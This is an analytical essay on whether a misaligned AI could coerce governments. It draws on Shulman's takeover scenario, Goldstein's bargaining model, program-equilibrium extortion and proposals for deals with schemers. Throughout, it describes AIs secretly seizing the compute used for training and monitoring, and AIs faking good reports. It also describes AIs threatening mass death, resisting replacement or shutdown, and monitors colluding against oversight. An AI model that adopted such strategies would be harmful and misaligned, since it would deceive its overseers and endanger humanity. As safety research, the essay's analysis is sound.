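In recent tests and incidents, AI agents have put pressure on individuals, some of them fictional. Nobody can run an experiment in which an AI threatens a real government, so arguments about whether it would succeed rely on scenarios, models and comparisons with human coercers. The researcher Carl Shulman, who has compared AI takeover with the conquest of Mexico, described one of the fullest scenarios in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*.

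### An AI that bargains like a superpower

In Shulman's story, AI systems whose aims differ from their makers' gain control of the computers on which people train and monitor them, and nobody notices. The reports still look good, so people go on building. If the AIs can wait, they don't need to threaten anyone. People build automated factories and armies, and one day the machines stop obeying orders, which is brute force in Schelling's sense.

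Some AIs may not be able to wait, because their developers plan to replace them with newer models or because somebody might find them out. Shulman thinks such an AI could bargain. If it had shown that it could kill most of the people in every country, a government that discovered what it was doing might want to destroy the data centres it runs on, but would have to consider how the AI could retaliate. In Shulman's view the AI would be "playing at the level of the superpowers", and governments could no longer treat it like a criminal.

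The AI would mainly demand that governments leave it alone while it builds machines and factories that can keep it running without people. This is deterrence, so the AI would avoid the difficulties that Schelling saw in compellence. Ordinary deterrence roughly preserves the status quo, but here the AI would become less dependent on people each day that governments left it alone.

Patel objected that a government would do better to let most of its population die than to lose all power to the AI, since the AI obviously makes its demands in order to take over. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which they might catch up with the AI, or its promises of good treatment might be true.

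In the rule v < (p − q) × H, the objection is that q, the chance of disaster after complying, is close to 1. Suppose leaders see a 90 percent chance of mass death if they attack the data centres and a 50 percent chance of an equal disaster if they don't. They would then accept any demand worth less than 40 on a scale where the disaster is 100. If they put the chance of disaster after complying at 85 percent, the limit falls to 5. Shulman's case therefore depends on leaders believing that complying would make disaster less likely. It also depends on them believing the 90 percent figure, even though the AI would be killing the people who keep its computers running.

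Shulman pairs the threats with offers. A country that is behind in AI might give the AI a site and workers in return for technology that would let it catch up. The country could check the benefits that arrived at once, and a leader who hesitated would know that a rival might accept. Patel hoped that not even China or Russia would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that the AI could treat its partners better afterwards using few of its resources, so the offer was "not totally unbelievable". He said the AI could also threaten individual leaders. He cited the conquistadors' local allies as evidence that human factions might do much of the work.

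He thought the threat of mass death would be enough to hold off many countermeasures, but not enough for a takeover by itself. He put the chance of a forcible takeover by any route, including those without threats, at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

### Being believed without making an example of anyone

In Shulman's scenario, the AI has already proved its power when the bargaining begins. Conquerors usually did that by punishing somebody, but an AI could use some kinds of evidence that they lacked.

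Companies and government institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, so a government may know what a model can do before it makes any demand. These results are better evidence than a boast because the testers have no interest in making a threat succeed, but they bear only on the AI's means. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. The copy that makes the threat may also lack the tools the model had during testing. As in the earlier example, proof of means makes targets more afraid of what happens after they comply, so it adds less to the coercer's leverage than one might expect. Defenders can also learn of the danger from the published results.

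A new copy of a model may also inherit a record from other copies. *AI Identity* (2026) treats two deployments of the same trained model as sharing one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently in context. A government with access to the model could run it a thousand times, refuse its demands each time and see what it did, which no town could do with a conqueror. The resulting record would be evidence of the model's will and, if the copies kept their promises, of assurance too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects copies to be highly correlated in whether their aims fit what people intended, though he warns that each copy might want power only for itself.

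The record is only as informative as the tests behind it. The blackmail tests in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, for instance, did not show whether a model would carry out its threat. The government would also have to know which model it was dealing with. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, after which nobody can tell which AI authorised a disputed action. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that someone could register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly swap in a different model.

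Even a stable identity helps a coercer only if abandoning it means losing something valuable. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) compares the future income from a reputation with what an agent can gain by betraying it and starting again under a new name. If a reputation is worth 100 and a new identity would recover 80 of that, betrayal is profitable whenever it brings in more than 20. Ransomware groups have this problem, and AI agents may be able to change names more easily than they can.

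An AI could also give one government a small demonstration of its power in private, as ransomware groups do when they unlock a file. Leaders could then give way without public humiliation, which was one of Schelling's obstacles to compellence. But while one unlocked file is good evidence that the group can unlock the rest, a small demonstration is weak evidence that an AI can kill millions. It may also reveal a weakness that the target can then repair. Patel imagined a harmless demonstration that everyone would notice, which would be stronger evidence but would alert every government at once.

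Public fear could give an AI some credibility before it has proved anything. Goldstein cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. In Kreps and Wilson's example, most of the cities submitted when they put the chance that the conqueror was strong at one in ten. But their strong conqueror spares those who obey, while people who fear extinction imagine an AI that spares nobody. That fear can make targets less willing to comply, as a massacre of people who had surrendered can. Some leaders may instead underestimate the AI. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and leaders who are sure of winning will not bargain.

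### Threats and promises written in code

An AI might also make its commitments readable. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

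In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma played once, both sides defect. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Each then earns 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004.

The same method can support extortion. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that read each other can sustain, in a single meeting, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. Suppose a coercer can do harm worth 100 whatever the target does. An agreement in which the target pays 95 is stable, because the target can't guarantee itself anything better than a loss of 100. An agreement in which it pays nothing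 is also stable. Readable code would make both threats and refusals believable, but it wouldn't determine which side gets its way.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason. An AI that could bind itself to erase private information would solve a problem that ransomware groups have, which is that victims can't be sure the group will delete their stolen data if they pay. The same ability could make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

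So far the idea works better in theory than in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Advanced AI models are even harder to read, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from written rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to players who can see only part of each other's programs, which is closer to a government's position. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* has language models judge what an opponent's code means instead of proving what it will do. A target that relied on this method would be trusting one AI's judgement of another.

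An AI could avoid some of these difficulties by using a short program that anyone could read to carry out the threat, much as the Jigsaw ransomware deleted files on a timer. The target would still have to check that this program was the one running and that it controlled something dangerous.

Targets may let AI systems answer threats for them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that represents the victim of a threat. The model should never give in to bluffs, to threats nobody could carry out or to harms too small to matter, and should always give in to highly effective threats. These instructions are sensible for a single case, but a coercer that knew them would know how strong a threat it needed.

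### Why showing its power could ruin an AI

None of this helps an AI until its targets know that it exists and has demands, and a misaligned AI has strong reasons to hide. Shulman pointed out that large data centres are few and easy to identify, so AIs would be most vulnerable at the start. He expected a takeover to begin in secret if possible.

*Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the choices facing a hostile superintelligence, explains that an early attack might do far less damage than intended, and that people who learned who was responsible would probably shut the AI down and delete every copy they could find. More preparation would make success more likely but give people more time to notice. A demonstration involves a similar trade-off, because a small one proves little and a large one may lead people to shut the AI down. If the demonstration failed, as American officials feared a demonstration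 of the atomic bomb might in 1945, the AI might not get to make another.

The AI's dependence on people also makes its threat less believable. According to *Extinction Attacks*, computers would wear out within a few years if nobody ran the mines, chip factories and power grids that support them. An AI that killed most of humanity too early would therefore destroy itself. It would resemble Kreps and Wilson's weak conqueror, who would rather leave defiance unpunished. Once the AI has its own factories, the threat becomes believable, but by then it needs much less from governments. The period when the threat is believable and the AI still has something to gain from it may be short.

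Lesser threats would avoid this problem, since an AI could cause a great deal of harm without endangering its own power supply. But they would justify only smaller concessions, and a government facing a limited threat would have more reason to shut the AI down.

Governments could act together, though not quite as the targets did in the ten-target game. Refusing together helped those targets because the coercer could punish only two of them, whereas an AI able to harm every country at once has no such limit. But governments can also shut down the AI's data centres, which removes the coercer instead of sharing out the punishment. Every country that hosts the AI would have to take part, because one safe host may be enough for it to survive. Shulman's separate offers are so dangerous because the AI could break the coalition by winning over a single state with enough computers and a grievance.

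### Goldstein on why bargaining could fail

If people could refuse an AI's threats or buy it off, its power would matter less. Goldstein argues that both sides might prefer a deal and still fail to reach one. His model covers AIs whose aims conflict with ours and whose power is about equal to humanity's. It would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, because such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting.

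He starts from the bargaining model of war. As in Sechser's account of the Finnish crisis, fighting destroys something, so there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two sides dispute a pot worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40.

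The range disappears if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 56 from war, and no split of 100 gives both that much. In this example a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 125 percent.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. AI abilities are hard to measure, and AIs often behave unpredictably in new settings. A war would probably involve unfamiliar methods, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and each has reason to bluff. The targets of a coercer without a record may therefore refuse because they sincerely expect to win. A demonstration would correct them, but would expose the AI to the dangers already described.

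A shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a pot worth 100 this year and 100 next year. War destroys a fifth of the pot, and the winner keeps the rest for both years. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning now but only a 10 percent chance next year. Fighting now gives them an average of 0.9 × 160, or 144. If they wait, they get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 80, or 72, from war, so it would leave them at most 28. Their total from waiting is at most 128, so they do better to attack now even if the AI gives up everything this year.

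Promising to leave humans at least 44 next year would prevent the war, but nothing would force the AI to keep that promise once it became stronger. The AI may expect humans to attack for this reason and strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same spiral as a security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will become stronger than they are and AI expects them to try to shut it down.

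Some bargains would change the balance of power between the AI and people. Accepting an off-switch would make the AI weaker, and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger. The Finns faced a similar problem in 1939, when the land Stalin wanted was also the land they needed for their defence. Gradual changes are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go, but Goldstein thinks AI progress may come in sudden jumps.

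A promise also has to bind the AI's successors, because developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when some variants leave humans a share of their resources and others keep everything. The selfish variants spread if the chance that monitors catch them, multiplied by the fraction of their resources they then lose, is smaller than the share the others give away. If the generous variants give away 10 percent and monitors catch half the selfish ones, the penalty must exceed 20 percent of a selfish variant's resources to stop them spreading. If the penalty is 40 percent but the monitors come from the same population of AIs, selfish variants outcompete the generous ones once they make up more than half of it, because too few monitors report them.

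Goldstein's third cause concerns limits on fighting. Schelling thought that enemies keep wars limited by recognising obvious lines, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein treats the choice of whether to respect these lines as an assurance game, like the one the ten targets played.

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
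|---|---|---|
| You fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You fight a limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

With these payoffs, limiting your own attacks is worthwhile only if you think the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Each side usually has that confidence because both have cities and civilians to lose. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing their neighbours. Without shared limits on attacks, an AI would also find it hard to convince anyone that it would stop after one more demand.

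The argument is stronger on shifting power than on missing lines. Data centres are expensive, fixed and visible, so at first an AI would have something like territory, as Shulman's remarks on vulnerability imply. The model also puts all AIs on one side. Carlsmith expects many somewhat weaker AIs to be working for people when the first superintelligence appears, which would narrow any gap in power, though he worries that they might join the superintelligence.

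### When an AI would skip the threats

Whether an AI threatens anyone depends on its other options. Carlsmith compares the AI's best way of seizing power with its best alternative, based on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI values success and how badly it wants to avoid failure. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth −50 and ordinary cooperation is worth 30. Seizing power is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 53 percent. If people make cooperation worth 60, the chance has to be above 73 percent. If cooperation is worth 30 but the AI has nothing to lose by failing, so that failure is worth 0, any chance above 30 percent is enough.

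An AI whose chances improve with time should wait. *Extinction Attacks* describes one that behaves well for decades while people give it more and more authority, until it no longer needs their consent. An AI that is almost sure to win by force doesn't need to convince anyone. Coercion suits an AI that can hurt people but is too weak to ignore them, and that expects its position to get worse. The most likely causes of that decline are being replaced or discovered, which are Shulman's reasons for moving early. An AI with modest goals might prefer to negotiate openly, which *Extinction Attacks* considers the best waiting strategy for humanity.

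Governments may also hope to restrain an AI by threatening to destroy it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts this would work because deterrence needs an opponent that weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and an AI outside human control may not do so. More specifically, Shulman argued that training constantly creates and destroys copies of a model, so the goals that persist through training may not include the survival of any one copy. If some copies and enough equipment to rebuild could survive a catastrophe, the threat of mutual destruction might not deter the AI much.

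The size of the effect depends on how much retaliation matters to the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike. With s as the chance that it succeeds, D the loss from retaliation if it fails and I the cost of striking, the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − s) × D) / s

If s is one half, I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If the attacker values its loss at only 100, the prize has to be worth more than 120. The formula is about states, but it suggests how much safety could be lost if an AI doesn't care about its copies.

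Shulman's own scenario limits the danger, because the equipment for rebuilding industry from a small stock would be extremely hard to make. Until an AI has that equipment, people can threaten the survival of every version with its goals, which it presumably cares about. But a threat to delete every copy must come with an assurance that people will spare the AI if it obeys. Developers routinely retire models, so an AI may expect them to replace it even if it behaves well. The compliance rule's p and q would then be nearly equal, and even a severe threat would give it little reason to obey.

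### Measuring, preparing and making deals

Goldstein wants better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict, more research into how AI models work internally, and war games. Better measurement would bring the two sides' estimates of who would win closer together. Published results might make a real threat more believable, but they would also expose a bluff. He also wants to cap the growth of AI abilities and stop AIs from improving AIs. These limits would address shifting power more directly, if governments could agree to them.

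Governments can also decide in advance how they will respond. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" for attacks, in which each human city could, for example, correspond to a particular cluster of computers. The list would supply one of the missing lines, but it might do little to deter an AI that is indifferent to its copies. *Preserving security* calls for monitoring, better secrecy about defences and teams ready to act if an AI escapes control. It also criticises developers for training AIs on the practices people use to detect malicious behaviour. Governments therefore have their own conflict between showing and hiding, because they must let the AI know of a warning for it to work but may need to keep the plan behind it secret.

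*Extinction Attacks* proposes keeping AI dependent on people by leaving human workers in the chip supply chain and connecting data centres to national grids. This would make a threat of mass death less believable, because carrying it out would still be suicidal for the AI. Companies would also have to give up some automation they want.

Deals could remove the reason for threats. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down preemptively, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Trust is stable if the AI would lose by fighting. If it would gain, people who realise this shut it down, and both sides lose the benefits of cooperation. *Human-AI Mutualism* likewise finds that halting the AI harms both sides and that a credible promise would avoid this, though the result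 depends on what evaluations of the AI show.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies the idea to "schemers", AIs that secretly conspire against their developers. Buck (2025), in *Linkpost*, explains that an AI powerful enough to take over would probably refuse to be bought, but a weaker one may have no better option. People could pay it to reveal itself and help them guard against later, more dangerous models. One reader argues in a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* that such deals would be very cheap if these AIs are satisfied with a tiny share of future resources. It is unknown how many would be satisfied with that.

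An AI that reveals its misalignment takes a large risk, since its developers could delete it after hearing its confession. It has no court to appeal to, and the company has no record of keeping promises to AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that both sides can soon complete and verify over deals that depend on trusting people for years. A coercer without a record has to do something similar, asking for something small and quickly proving that it keeps its side. Unlike paying a ransom, these deals reward an AI for giving up its secrecy. However, if models learned that confessing was rewarded, loyal ones might start making false confessions.

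### Promises between rival states

Shulman's AI finds partners because governments distrust each other, so promises between states would affect its leverage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In one of its four "strategic worlds", both would rather pause than race, but each fears that the other will keep racing and win. In another, the fear of falling behind outweighs the fear of catastrophe, and both race. A credible agreement could help both states pause in the first world but would do little in the second.

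Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy them as states. If it failed to convince them, they might attack before it gained that power. This is the same power shift as in Goldstein's model, with another government in place of the AI.

Many signals that make threats believable fail for such a promise. A state can sacrifice resources to show peaceful intentions, but an aggressive state would gain more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it was dominant. If being left alone is worth 50 to a peaceful state and 200 to an aggressive one, the aggressive one will match any sacrifice the peaceful one would make. Public promises constrain a government only while it cares about its reputation, and a state with overwhelming power may stop caring. Its leaders and their aims may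 also change.

Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a state recovers by behaving well, such as assets placed with a third party that it forfeits if it attacks. The deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and rapid growth from AI could make any sum that seems large today trivial. A stronger option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help to destroy another country. Rivals would have to verify every known system and rule out secret ones, and anyone with access to a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

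They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals may doubt that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States will get it or use it against them. A package of measures may then only need to make an early attack look like the worse gamble, and only until the rivals catch up.

The hardest promise to keep would be one about future systems, since AIs already help to build their successors. Each generation would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would mean deliberately making AIs' goals hard to change, even though being able to change them is one of the main protections against an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals.
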